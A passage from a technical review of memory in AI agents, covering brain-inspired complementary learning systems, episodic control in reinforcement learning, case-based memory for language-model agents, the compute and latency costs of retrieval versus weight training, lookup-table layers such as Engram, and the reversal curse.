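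Their model has three networks. A "teacher" represents the environment and produces a noisy output for each input. A "student" of the same size represents the neocortex and learns to predict the teacher's outputs. A "notebook" represents the hippocampus. It stores each example in one step and can replay it to the student later. In the main simulations, the student had 100 inputs and the notebook held 100 examples.

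With a noiseless teacher, more replay always improved the student's predictions. With a noisy teacher, replay improved the predictions at first and then made them worse, because the student began to learn the noise in the stored examples. When the noise was much stronger than the signal, any replay could make the predictions worse. The notebook recalled its examples accurately throughout but predicted new ones poorly.

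A simplified calculation shows why the best amount of consolidation depends on noise. Suppose the true output varies from one situation to another with variance S, and each recorded output includes noise with variance 1. The student starts with a prediction of zero and moves a share g of the way towards the recorded output. Its expected squared error against the true output is

(1 − g)² S + g²

which is smallest when g = S/(S + 1). With S = 4, the student should move 80% of the way. With S = 0.05, it should move only about 5% of the way, and copying the record in full would give an error of 1, twenty times that of learning nothing.

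Sun and colleagues propose that the brain stops consolidation near the best point, so the student keeps an incomplete memory of its examples while the notebook stores them in full. A system could estimate this point by withholding 10% to 20% of the stored examples from training and stopping when the error on them starts to rise. Initial learning speed is another clue, since a student learns faster from a more predictable teacher.

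The simulations show that full transfer leads to overfitting in a noisy environment, but the idea that the brain regulates consolidation in this way remains a hypothesis. The size of the simulated networks also makes the overfitting severe, because a linear student with as many weights as examples can fit all the noise, and overfitting in such networks is worst at about this ratio. Still, the stopping rule applies to any agent that trains its weights on its own records, including language models with sleep-like training phases.

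### The brain as a key-value memory

Gershman and colleagues instead propose that the hippocampus stores keys and the neocortex stores values, the content of the memories. In their account, recalling an event means matching the present situation to a key in the hippocampus, which then reactivates the content in the cortex. Experiments have found that cortical activity patterns from the original experience return during recall, and that this return depends on the hippocampus and is necessary for recall.

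Hippocampal activity also keeps similar situations easy to tell apart, as good keys must. In birds that hide food, researchers found distinct patterns for more than 100 hiding places, and the patterns differed even when a bird hid food twice in the same spot. When people learned overlapping routes, the hippocampal patterns for the shared stretches gradually became less alike than the patterns for different places.

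Keys that are separate from values could also explain how people know that they know something. People take less time to report whether they could answer a trivia question than to answer it. A familiar-sounding question can also strengthen the feeling of knowing the answer without improving recall. Both results make sense if the brain can detect a match between query and key before it retrieves the value.

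The researchers go further and argue that forgetting is mainly a failure of retrieval. In one set of experiments, people studied a series of word lists and then recalled the list before the latest one. Their success depended on the length of that list but not on the length of the latest one, so the later words had not simply pushed out the earlier ones. In another, people learned where words appeared on a screen. Over time they recalled fewer locations, but they recalled those as precisely as before. Supposedly lost memories can also return with a better cue. These findings show that the brain keeps some forgotten memories, but they don't rule out that it erases others. Gershman and colleagues call the links between key-value memory and the brain speculative, and they note that one prediction, that the separation of hippocampal patterns should be reversible, is untested.

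### What the brain can establish about machines

The brain is evidence that a fast store and a slow learner can work together in an agent that acts in the real world. Evidence from brain damage also shows that the two contribute different things. But we can't estimate from this how much a machine would gain from the same arrangement, because a computer can keep exact copies of millions of experiences and replay them at any time, so it doesn't face the same constraints.

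The analogy also doesn't fit neatly with the choice between weights and an external memory. The hippocampus stores memories by changing connections between cells, and so does the notebook in Sun and colleagues' model. If storing a record in an external memory must leave the others untouched, the hippocampus is a weight-based memory whose records overlap unusually little. The brain research therefore supports combining fast with slow learning, and separate with overlapping records, but it does not specifically support using a database.

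The brain theory and the network results are also not independent, because McClelland and colleagues built their theory partly on the successes and failures of artificial networks. Finding interference in a new network therefore only weakly confirms their account of the brain, and the existence of the hippocampus is weak evidence about how severe interference must be in a machine.

Typical agent memories also lack several features of human memory. *Continuum Memory Architectures for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that human memories fade without reinforcement, change when people recall them, and keep the order of events. A standard vector store has none of these features and simply returns the most similar items. Experiments on machines are needed to find out whether they would benefit from these or other features of the brain.

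### Acting on stored episodes

In *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* (2007), Lengyel and Dayan used the brain research to make the testable prediction that a strategy they called episodic control would help an agent most early in learning. With this strategy, the agent repeats whatever sequence of actions once brought a high reward. In a new environment, it has too little experience to estimate how well its actions work on average, so it can do better by repeating such a sequence until a slower learning system has enough experience to take over.

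*Model-Free Episodic Control* (Blundell, Uria and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea in video games with an agent that has no trained value network. The agent turns the screen image into a key. In the simplest version, it multiplies the 7,056 pixel values by a fixed random matrix to get 64 numbers, which roughly preserves the distances between images. It then looks up the key in each action's table. If the table has an exact match, the agent uses the stored value. Otherwise it averages the values of the nearest keys (11 in the Atari games). It takes the action with the highest value, except about once in 200 steps, when it picks an action at random.

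When a game ends, the agent works backwards through it and calculates the total reward R that followed each step. It then updates the table:

stored value = max(old stored value, R)

If the state and action are new, the table stores R. A single success therefore changes the agent's behaviour in the next game. The drawback is that a stored value can never fall. Suppose one action always earns 3 points, while another earns 10 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The second action averages only 1 point, but once it has earned 10, the table keeps that value and the agent prefers the action from then on. The rule suits games in which the same action in the same state always has the same result.

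On five Atari games, this agent learned faster at first than three weight-based agents: the deep Q-network, a version of it that uses prioritised replay to train more often on informative experiences, and A3C, which trains on its latest experience without a replay buffer. Weight-based agents eventually overtook it on two of the games, Q*bert and River Raid. Blundell and colleagues suggest that as games grew longer, each game provided relatively less new experience, while the weight-based agents could generalise to the later stages.

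A table has an advantage in these games because the same situations often recur exactly. Each game starts in one of only 30 states, and the agent found exact matches for 10% to 60% of its lookups. The researchers therefore added three tasks in a three-dimensional maze, where fewer than 0.1% of lookups had an exact match. In a task that rewarded collecting apples and penalised touching lemons, A3C took more than 40 million steps to match what the episodic agent had achieved in fewer than 3 million frames. In a harder maze with rare rewards, the episodic agent learned a profitable strategy in 20 to 30 million frames, and A3C never found one. In the easiest task, which had only apples, A3C eventually overtook the episodic agent.

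In the maze, table keys from a network trained to compress images worked better than random ones, and averaging over more neighbours improved the final scores. Both findings suggest that the agent was generalising between similar scenes, and that the network that produced the keys helped it do so.

### Fast values and slow keys

That compression network learned from images alone, so nothing in its training indicated which details mattered for the score. In Neural Episodic Control, Pritzel and colleagues used the rewards to train the keys. They call each of the agent's tables a differentiable neural dictionary. "Differentiable" means that gradient descent can trace an error in the output back through the lookup and adjust the keys, the values and the network that computes the keys.

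In a lookup, a stored key at distance d from the query gets the weight

1 / (d² + 0.001)

The agent then divides each weight by the total. With three neighbours at squared distances of 0, 0.009 and 0.099, the weights are 1,000, 100 and 10, and the nearest record supplies 90% of the answer. When all neighbours are far away, the weights become more equal, so the agent does not rely on one distant record.

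The value that the agent writes combines rewards it has received with an estimate of what follows. It adds up the next 100 rewards, discounting each by 1% more than the one before, and then adds the table's best estimate for the state it has reached:

value = r₁ + 0.99 r₂ + … + 0.99⁹⁹ r₁₀₀ + 0.99¹⁰⁰ × (best estimate 100 steps later)

The last factor is about 0.37, so one reward can raise the stored values of all 100 steps that led to it. In ordinary Q-learning, the method behind the deep Q-network, the effect of a reward spreads back only one step at a time. If the key is already in the table, the agent moves its stored value towards the new one, and it can make a large change because the other records keep their values.

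The keys change much more slowly. Every 16 frames, the agent draws 32 past experiences from a buffer of 100,000 and uses them to make a small gradient update to the network, the stored keys and the stored values. Slow training keeps old records usable, because if the network changed quickly, new images would soon produce keys that no longer matched the stored keys of similar scenes. The agent can still use new experience at once because it writes to the memory quickly.

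Pritzel and colleagues compared the agents on 57 Atari games. The table gives the median score across games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is human performance.

| Frames (hours of play) | Neural Episodic Control | Model-Free Episodic Control | Deep Q-network | Deep Q-network with prioritised replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (5) | 16.7% | 12.8% | −0.7% | −2.4% |
| 4 million (19) | 36.0% | 26.6% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
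| 10 million (46) | 54.6% | 45.4% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| 20 million (93) | 72.0% | 55.9% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| 40 million (185) | 83.3% | 61.9% | 52.7% | 89.0% |

The pattern fits Lengyel and Dayan's prediction. Both episodic agents led from the start, and one slower learner had passed them by 40 million frames. By mean score, the weight-based agents moved ahead sooner. Three had higher means than Neural Episodic Control at 20 million frames, and all five in the study did at 40 million. A few games with very high scores can dominate a mean, so the median is a better guide to performance on a typical game. But the means show that the weight-based agents were far ahead on some games.

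The early lead can't be credited to the table alone, because the agents differed in other ways. Pritzel and colleagues suspect that the table, the 100-step values and the trained network all contributed. Long reward sequences were not enough by themselves, since two deep Q-network variants that used them still scored slightly below random play after a million frames. To keep training stable, the weight-based agents also had to treat all rewards above 1 as equal, which hid the value of large rewards in games such as Ms. Pac-Man. On Pong and Boxing, where this limit makes no difference, Neural Episodic Control still learned much faster but did not reach a higher final score.

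Both kinds of agent in this comparison store experiences. The deep Q-network keeps up to a million of them in its replay buffer but uses them only to train its weights. The episodic agents consult their records directly when they choose an action, which is why a new experience can take effect so soon.

These scores are from agents of 2016 and 2017, and weight-based learning has since become much faster. EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a network to predict how a game will unfold and uses it to plan. It exceeded the median human score across 26 Atari games after two hours of play. The deep Q-network therefore started slowly because of how it was trained as well as because it stored knowledge in weights.

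### Combining stored episodes with weight changes

Later work tried to combine the speed of a table with the generalisation of a network in one agent. *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks* (2018) argued that table-based agents generalise poorly and that the two kinds of learner complement each other. Jain and Lindsey (2018), in *A neural network model of complementary learning systems*, trained a model that could use both retrieved observations and a weight-based module. The retrieved observations helped early in learning, and the model came to rely on them less over time, although nothing in its training required this.

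In memory-based parameter adaptation, which Sprechmann and colleagues introduced in 2018, the system retrieves stored examples that resemble the current input, trains the network's output weights on them for a few steps, makes its prediction and then discards the changes. In the two-weight example, once the second value had changed, the system would retrieve the new record for a query with the second key, take one full step and answer correctly. It would then restore the old weights, so the first key would still give 1 instead of 2.2. The system avoids lasting interference, but has to search and train each time it answers. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* relates this kind of learning from retrieved items to complementary learning systems, in which stored instances also help to train a slower learner.

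A network can also learn to store information quickly in weights. *Metalearned Neural Memory* (Munkhdalai, Sordoni and colleagues, 2019) uses a small network as the memory. To write to it, a second network, the controller, supplies a key and a value, and the system changes the memory's weights so that the key produces the value. Ordinary gradient descent may need several steps to do this reliably, so the researchers trained the whole system over many episodes to make a single update enough. Fast writing therefore depends on long training beforehand. The memory also has a fixed size and starts afresh in every episode, so it doesn't provide lasting storage.

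External memory can also help a rule learned in weights apply to new material. Sinha, Webb and Cohen (2020), in *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning*, gave a model picture puzzles in which each row contains the same three images in any order, and the model has to supply the missing one. One part of the model processes the images and another learns the procedure. The two interact only through a key-value memory, so the learned procedure can't depend on particular images. The model solved puzzles made entirely of new images almost perfectly, even when training had used as few as three of the 100 images. Two networks without this separation did not generalise in this way, although one of them had an external memory. An external memory can generalise much better than a table of past answers when trained weights determine how to use it.

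### Stored cases in language-model agents

Episodic control found a new use with language models, because retraining a large model after every task takes a lot of computation. *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) continues the earlier research by having a language model describe each state before the agent stores it. Other systems store whole tasks. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls this case-based memory and notes that it preserves past events in detail and gives the agent verifiable examples to imitate.

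In *Memento*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) built such an agent for research questions that require web searches and other tools. One frozen language model plans the work and another carries it out. After each task, the system stores a case consisting of the task, the plan and whether it succeeded. For a new task, it retrieves a few similar cases, including failures, and adds them to the planner's context window.

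The simpler version of Memento ranks cases by how similar their task descriptions are to the new task's. The other version learns which cases are useful. Its theoretical form follows Neural Episodic Control, estimating a case's value by averaging the outcomes of similar occasions when the agent retrieved it. Because the planner chooses cases only once per task, the working system can use a simpler method, a small network that predicts whether a case will lead to success. This version still learns by changing weights, but only in the part that searches the memory.

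Adding the case memory raised accuracy on a collection of seven question-answering datasets from 72.2% to 80.4%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, it raised accuracy from 17.4% to 24.4%. Cases also helped with unfamiliar kinds of question. When the agent stored cases from four of the seven datasets, accuracy on the other three rose by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points. In a test on the seven datasets, retrieving one case raised accuracy from 72.2% to 77.9%, retrieving four raised it to 78.5%, and retrieving 32 did no better than four.

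The evidence that Memento keeps learning as cases accumulate is weaker. Over five rounds on the question-answering data, the version with learned retrieval improved from 80.5% to 85.4%. But the version without any cases improved from 78.7% to 84.5%, so something other than the case memory accounts for most of the gain. The advantage from cases shrank from 1.8 points to about 1 over the five rounds. Zhou and colleagues say performance levelled off because the dataset was small, with about 3,000 training examples, and soon left few new cases to store.

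The paper also reports that Memento outperformed agents whose weights had been trained for the same research tasks, but this comparison provides little evidence about the effect of memory. The trained agents used a model with 7 billion weights, while Memento used the much stronger GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Even without its case memory, Memento scored 72.2%, against 60.5% for the best of the trained agents. A fair test would give both methods the same model and the same experience.

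*Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) criticises many agent memories for storing experience as undifferentiated text, and proposes separating facts, constraints and skills. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), Zhou, Guo and a larger team kept the agent's language model frozen and replaced past cases with skills, which are folders of instructions and code. When the agent fails a training task, a language model identifies the skill most responsible and rewrites it, or creates a new one if the skill keeps failing. The system tests each change and reverses it if the test fails.

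They compared this with a version that could not revise its skills, using questions from GAIA, a varied set for AI assistants, and Humanity's Last Exam. On 65 unseen GAIA questions, accuracy was 66.0% with revision and 52.3% without it, a difference of about nine questions. The agent never used most of the skills it had improved during training, because no test question was similar enough. On 342 unseen questions from Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was 38.7% with revision and 17.9% without it. These questions came from the same eight subject areas as the training questions, and a skill refined on one biology question often helped with another.

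## The cost of using each kind of memory

Memento stores a new case without any training, but its planner has to read the retrieved cases again for every task. Compared with training, retrieval shifts most of the computation from when the agent learns something to when it uses it. Which method takes less computation overall therefore depends largely on how often the agent will need what it has learned.

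### Where the time goes

A language model that answers from its weights makes one pass through the network for each token. Nearly all the work is multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results, so each weight takes about two operations per token. *RAGO* (Jiang, Alonso and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to run retrieval systems efficiently, uses this estimate for texts of up to about 1,000 tokens. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token, however many facts it stores.

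An agent with an external memory must embed the question (turn it into a query vector), search the index and read the retrieved text. Reading the text takes the same two operations per weight per token. The agent must also keep the text's attention keys and values in graphics processor (GPU) memory and use them to generate every token of its answer.

The usual estimate for training is six operations per weight per token. Two are for the prediction, two for passing the error back through the layers, and two for calculating how each weight should change. Training a LoRA adapter takes about four, because the original weights stay fixed.

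### How many questions pay for training

Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens of documents and a model with 8 billion weights. If it retrieves 4,000 tokens for each question, reading them takes 2 × 8 billion × 4,000, or about 6.4 × 10¹³ operations. One training pass over all the documents takes 6 × 8 billion × 100,000, or about 4.8 × 10¹⁵. The training pass therefore costs as much as the reading for 75 questions. The number of weights cancels out of the comparison, which leaves

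break-even questions = 3 × (training passes) × (training tokens) / (retrieved tokens per question)

| Case | Questions needed to repay training |
|---|---|
| One pass over 100,000 tokens, 4,000 tokens retrieved | 75 |
| The same, but training only an adapter | 50 |
| 500 tokens retrieved | 600 |
| 4,000 tokens retrieved from a cache at a tenth of the price | 750 |
| 100 training passes | 7,500 |
| 1,000 training passes | 75,000 |
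| One pass, compared with reading all 100,000 tokens for each question | about 1 |

The cost of storing knowledge in weights depends mostly on the number of training passes over the documents. One pass is rarely enough to store facts reliably, and the models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained from scratch needed 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach 2 bits per weight. A model that has already had extensive training may need fewer. But the operator has to pay for training again whenever the documents change, so the agent must answer enough questions between changes to justify the cost.

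In the last row, the agent reads 25 times as many tokens per question, which by itself lowers the figure from 75 to 3. Attention lowers it further, to about 1. Because attention processes each token using the keys and values of all earlier ones, reading L tokens adds about 2 × L² × (number of layers) × (vector length) operations. With 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, which is typical for a model of this size, attention adds only 7% to the operations for reading 4,000 tokens. For 100,000 tokens it adds 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, more than the 1.6 × 10¹⁵ for the weights. An agent that reads all its documents for every question therefore uses nearly as much computation per question as one training pass does.

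Caching can remove most of the reading cost. If many requests begin with the same text, the provider can store the attention keys and values for that text and reuse them. *Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026) reports that providers charge about a tenth of the normal input price for such text. This helps an agent that loads the same notes every time, but much less if each search returns different passages. Caches also take up GPU memory, and providers often clear them between sessions.

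The calculation covers only computation and assumes that the trained model answers as well as the one that retrieves. If the trained model's answers are worse, the two are not equivalent for any number of questions.

### Why search is usually the smaller part

The work a search takes depends on how much of the index the system scans. Jiang, Alonso and colleagues estimate the amount of data scanned by multiplying the number of vectors by the bytes per vector and the share of vectors scanned. In their largest example, the index has 64 billion vectors, each compressed to 96 bytes, and a search scans 0.1% of them. Each query therefore scans 6.1 gigabytes, which would take one processor core about a third of a second at the speed they measured.

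At that scale, search can take more processing time than running the language model. In their simulations of an 8-billion-weight model, calibrated against real hardware, search took 86% of the processing time when prompts and answers were short and 31% when they were longer. But a single document of 100,000 to 10 million tokens needs only about 1,000 to 100,000 vectors. Searching these took at most 0.4% of the total time, even when the system compared the query with every vector.

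An individual agent's memory is usually closer to the smaller size. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) reports a search time of 14 milliseconds for an agent that retrieves written instructions. Adding those instructions to the prompt raised the model's reading time from 63 to 280 milliseconds, an increase about 16 times as long as the search. The paper proposes converting the instructions into a vector and adding it to the model's internal activity. This cuts the reading time to 71 milliseconds, but preparing the vector takes another 208. Including the search, the total time before the answer begins is 293 milliseconds, almost the same as with text.

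Index search takes less than 0.05% of the average time per question in *ElasticMem* (2026), another agent memory that stores internal vectors instead of text. Both papers measured their own systems, but the small share of time taken by search agrees with the calculation from index size.

The location of a memory store can affect search time more than its size does. Khan and Lipizzi measured about 0.1 milliseconds for a search inside the agent's own program. A request to a cloud database takes about 110 milliseconds, a call to an embedding service over the network takes 200 to 400 milliseconds, and one step of the language model takes about a second. If the agent searches 20 times before replying, local searches add a total of 1.7 milliseconds and cloud searches add 2.2 seconds, not counting the embedding.

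They also tested whether slow searches could affect an agent's decisions. The agent worked through 24 security alerts, half of them duplicates, and could check its memory before investigating one. It had 100 milliseconds of search time for each group of six alerts. With the local store, it investigated none of the 12 duplicates. With a delay of 110 milliseconds per search, it investigated an average of 7.2. No search could finish within the limit at that speed, so the experiment shows what happens when an agent has to skip its memory checks, but gives little evidence of how often real agents face such a limit.

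"Retrieval" can also include much more than the index search. *PreCoMem* (2026) counts reading the memory, scoring the records and re-ranking them as retrieval. The slowest 5% of its retrievals took at least 3.86 seconds, and the slowest 5% of its complete answers took at least 4.36 seconds. These figures leave little time for writing the answer, but they don't show that the index search was slow.

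### Measured delays in agent memories

In *Agent Memory*, Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested nine external memories and a model that reads the full history, using the same language model and hardware where possible. The test used 300 questions about five long conversation histories, which totalled 1.8 million tokens. On one H100, a data-centre GPU, the delay before the first token of an answer ranged from 0.10 seconds for Mem0, which searches a list of short facts, to 22.6 seconds for SimpleMem, which has a language model plan the search, examine the results and decide whether to search again.

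Reading a full history of about 360,000 tokens took even longer, about 38 seconds per question with GPT-4.1-mini over the internet. Most of the external memories were therefore faster to use, but many took hours to build. The table gives the totals for writing the memories and answering all 300 questions with a model of 32 billion weights.

| System | How it stores the history | Correct answers | Total time | Energy (kilojoules) |
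|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Text passages with a word index | 47.0% | 16 minutes | 582 |
| embedRAG | Text passages with a vector index | 39.8% | 14 minutes | 495 |
| HippoRAG v2 | A graph of passages, facts and names | 44.3% | 44 minutes | 1,339 |
| Mem0 | Short facts that a language model extracts and updates | 32.0% | 4.0 hours | 4,878 |
| A-Mem | Linked notes that a language model revises | 42.7% | 11.8 hours | 14,864 |
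| Letta | Records that a language model manages with tools | 27.7% | 14.4 hours | 15,429 |

The simplest systems used the fewest resources, and BM25 was also the most accurate. Omri and colleagues caution that word matching suits many of their test questions but works less well when a question uses different words from the stored text or needs several facts. Still, the table contains no evidence that using more resources to write to memory generally leads to better answers.

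These results also show that adding an experience to an external memory can take more than one small computation. A language model that reads an experience once to take notes on it uses two operations per weight per token, a third of what a training pass with the same model uses. Systems that reread earlier notes whenever they add new ones can use more than that. For Letta, A-Mem and a similar system called MIRIX, the number of tokens processed grew faster than the history. Search time barely changed as one user's history grew from 64,000 to 1 million tokens.

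Slow writes to memory can also delay learning. Omri and colleagues replayed a series of tasks in which a new session began every five seconds and later sessions depended on earlier ones. BM25 stored a session in about a millisecond, while Mem0 and MIRIX took about 10 seconds, and some writes took more than 100 seconds. Five systems sometimes searched their memories before the previous session had been stored, which they could have avoided only by making the user wait.

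Average delays can also hide occasional long ones. For the two plain indexes, the slowest 5% of answers took at least 1.3 times as long as the median answer. Letta's slowest 5% took at least 3.9 times as long as its median, because the language model decides how many searches to make. An operator can limit the number of searches, at the risk of missing a record.

### Measurements and survey ratings

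Surveys often compare weights and external memory in tables of strengths and weaknesses. These tables help to identify what to measure, but a rating such as "low update cost" can't replace a measurement. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 218 papers partly by whether the memory is inside or outside the model. That distinction doesn't predict the cost of using the memory. All six systems in the table above are external memories, yet the slowest took about 60 times as long as the fastest.

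In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI*, Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that learning continuously through weight updates would be impractically slow and expensive, but they don't measure this. They all work for Kioxia, which makes storage devices and would benefit from wider use of external memory. For a model with 8 billion weights, one training pass over a 1,000-token experience takes 4.8 × 10¹³ operations, fewer than reading 4,000 retrieved tokens once. The claim is plausible if each experience needs hundreds of passes or every user needs separate weights, but it doesn't hold for every update.

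### Preparing text before the agent needs it

RETRO, which Borgeaud and colleagues introduced in 2022, was an early large-scale attempt to replace weights with lookup. As it generates text, it repeatedly searches a database of trillions of tokens and feeds the retrieved passages into the network through additional attention layers. Jiang, Alonso and colleagues cite it as evidence that a model with retrieval can match one with about ten times as many weights.

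Retrieval reduces computation by a smaller factor than it reduces the number of weights. In their example, a model with 8 billion weights reads 512 tokens, most of them retrieved, and writes 256. A model with 70 billion weights reads only the 32-token question and also writes 256. Multiplying weights by tokens gives 6,144 billion for the smaller model and 20,160 billion for the larger one, 3.3 times as much. Once the simulation included the search of 64 billion vectors, the smaller model answered only 1.5 times as many questions per chip as the larger one.

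*Memory³* (2024) tries to avoid the repeated reading by processing each reference text in advance and storing the attention keys and values, which the model can later load directly. The full set for its database would take up 7,340 terabytes. To reduce this, the system keeps keys and values for only half the layers, uses 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) instead of 40, and retains 8 of every 128 tokens for each head. Together these steps reduce the size by a factor of 160, to about 46 terabytes, before the system compresses the individual vectors. The model saves computation but still needs far more storage than the original text would.

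A long text takes up memory even after the model has read it, because its keys and values stay in a cache. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) reports that an 8-billion-weight model's maximum throughput on one H100 fell by a factor of 77 when the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens, because the larger cache left room for fewer requests at once. The paper uses training to make this cache much smaller.

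A Cartridge is a small set of trained keys and values for one document. It starts as the keys and values of the document's first few hundred or thousand tokens. The language model then generates questions and answers about different parts of the document. Training adjusts only the Cartridge, leaving the model frozen, until the model's next-token probabilities are close to those it would give with the relevant part in its context window. Training on the document's text alone produced a Cartridge that could reproduce the text but was poor at answering other kinds of questions.

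In the researchers' tests, Cartridges matched the quality of reading the document, used 38.6 times less memory, and let the system produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The researchers also made a Cartridge for a 484,000-token textbook, although the model's context window holds only 128,000 tokens. An operator can add a Cartridge for a new document without changing the others, as with the separate adapters of parametric RAG.

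Training a Cartridge for an 8-billion-weight model took about 30 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, with software that the researchers had not optimised. If the GPUs ran at 40% of their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, training used 5.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1,200 times the single training pass in the break-even example. The Cartridge would save that much computation after about 1,400 questions if the alternative were to read 100,000 tokens each time, or after about 90,000 questions if the alternative were to retrieve 4,000 tokens. These figures count only the computation saved on reading. When many users ask about the same documents, the smaller cache can matter more, because it lets each GPU serve more users at once.

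### Lookup tables inside the network

Other designs reduce the computation that weight-based memory requires by using only a few of the weights for each token. For example, a memory layer is a large key-value table whose contents are learned during training. The layer reads only the best-matching rows for each token, so adding rows lets it store more with little extra computation.

Comparing a query with millions of keys would be slow, but *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) introduced a shortcut. The layer has two lists of half-keys, and each full key combines one entry from each list. Two lists of 1,024 half-keys give about a million full keys. The layer splits the query in two, scores the 2,048 half-keys, and keeps the best k from each list. A full key's score is the sum of its two half-scores, so the best k full keys must be among the combinations of the half-keys it kept.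 A 12-layer transformer with one such memory outperformed a 24-layer transformer and was twice as fast.

In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) enlarged the table to 64 million rows, which hold 128 billion weights. They added it to a model with 1.3 billion ordinary weights and compared the result with Llama 2, a 7-billion-weight model that took ten times as many operations to train. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the table raised the small model's score from 32.6 to 62.1, close to Llama 2's 64.0. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, it raised accuracy from 7.8% to 20.8%, still below Llama 2's 25.1%.

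The table saves computation but not storage. At 16 bits per weight, it takes up 256 gigabytes, more than three times the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100. Its speed depends almost entirely on how fast the hardware can fetch the selected rows. Berges and colleagues wrote new software that fetched 3 terabytes per second, compared with less than 0.4 for the standard version, and they say that wide use will require more engineering. Because each token uses only a few rows, developers can also limit forgetting by training only a few of them.

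In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) at DeepSeek and Peking University present Engram, a table that can stay outside the GPU. They argue that ordinary transformers waste computation on recognising fixed phrases. An earlier analysis found that a model needed about six layers to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a particular person.

Engram looks up such phrases in a table. For each token, it takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens as two sequences. Eight hash functions (fixed formulas that turn text into row numbers) select rows for each sequence, which gives 16 rows. The network then compares the retrieved content with its current internal state and multiplies that content by a number between 0 and 1, which can reduce the effect of a row that doesn't fit the context, for instance because two unrelated phrases share it.

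The researchers then asked how much of a model should consist of lookup tables. Their baseline was a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its feed-forward layers into many parts, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. They kept the total number of weights and the computation per token constant, and moved some of the inactive weights, those not used for a given token, from experts to Engram. The prediction error followed a U-shaped curve, lowest when Engram had 20% to 25% of the inactive weights and rising when too few experts were left for computation. At about 10 billion weights, the error fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109 near the best split.

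In a larger test, two models each had 26.7 billion weights and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 5.7 billion of its weights in Engram. Its accuracy on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, was 60.4%, compared with 57.4% for the model without Engram. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the scores were 55.9% with Engram and 50.9% without it. The gains were smaller on two tests of factual recall, at 1.9 points on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA.

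Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning to the work that lookup saves the early layers. Activity in layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to activity in about layer 12 of the baseline. When they switched Engram off after training, the model kept 29% to 44% of its performance on factual tests and 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. The model had learned to depend on Engram's table, so this test may exaggerate how much factual knowledge the table stores.

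Since Engram's row numbers depend only on the text, the system can fetch the rows while the GPU is still computing earlier layers. In a speed test, keeping a table of 100 billion weights in the computer's ordinary memory reduced the throughput of a 4-billion-weight model by 1.9% and that of an 8-billion-weight model by 2.8%. A very large lookup table can slow a model only slightly, but an agent can't add a new experience to it with a single write, because the rows' contents are learned in training.

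## Generalisation in models trained from scratch on controlled data

The break-even calculation assumed that a trained model answers as well as one that retrieves. That is reasonable for questions that closely resemble the training text, but less so for questions that need the same information in another form. The difference is hard to study in ordinary language models because no one can check all of their training text to see whether it contained a correct answer or the model inferred it.

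Invented facts remove this ambiguity. Suppose a model is trained on the statement "femp are more dangerous than glon", and no other text mentions either. It can then learn that glon are less dangerous than femp only by inference. Researchers can fine-tune an existing model on such facts, which controls its exposure to them but not the reasoning skills it already has. Training a new model from scratch controls both, but is less realistic because the models are small and their training texts are artificial. Such experiments can show that a difference exists and isolate its cause, but not how often it matters to a working agent.

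### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure described in *The Reversal Curse*: a model that has learned from its training text that X is Y's son often can't name X when asked who Y's son is. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the researchers had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions of celebrities, paired them at random, and fine-tuned models on the resulting sentences. In one sentence, Daphne Barrington was the director of "A Journey Through Time". When given the description and asked for the name, a model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random word.

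The way training works may explain this. A gradient step on "Plato taught Aristotle" makes "Aristotle" more likely after "Plato taught". It does not make "Plato" more likely after a mention of Aristotle, because "Plato" was not the word to predict there. The weights work like a key-value store with "Plato taught" as the key and "Aristotle" as the value, so a query that contains only the value matches no key.

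If this is right, a different training objective should help, and it does. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns to predict the next token, with GLM, which learns to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. On one reversed task, GLM answered about 80% of questions correctly and Llama none. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and also greatly improved performance on reversals. The curse therefore comes from the usual way of training language models and is not an unavoidable result of storing facts in weights. But these remedies are designed only for reversal, which is one of many ways a later question can differ from the training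 text.

### The same facts in weights and in context

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the same documents in its context window. For the largest sets, they put only an eighth of the documents in context, because the sets repeated many facts and longer contexts made the model less accurate. They then measured which of several possible answers had the highest likelihood under the model.

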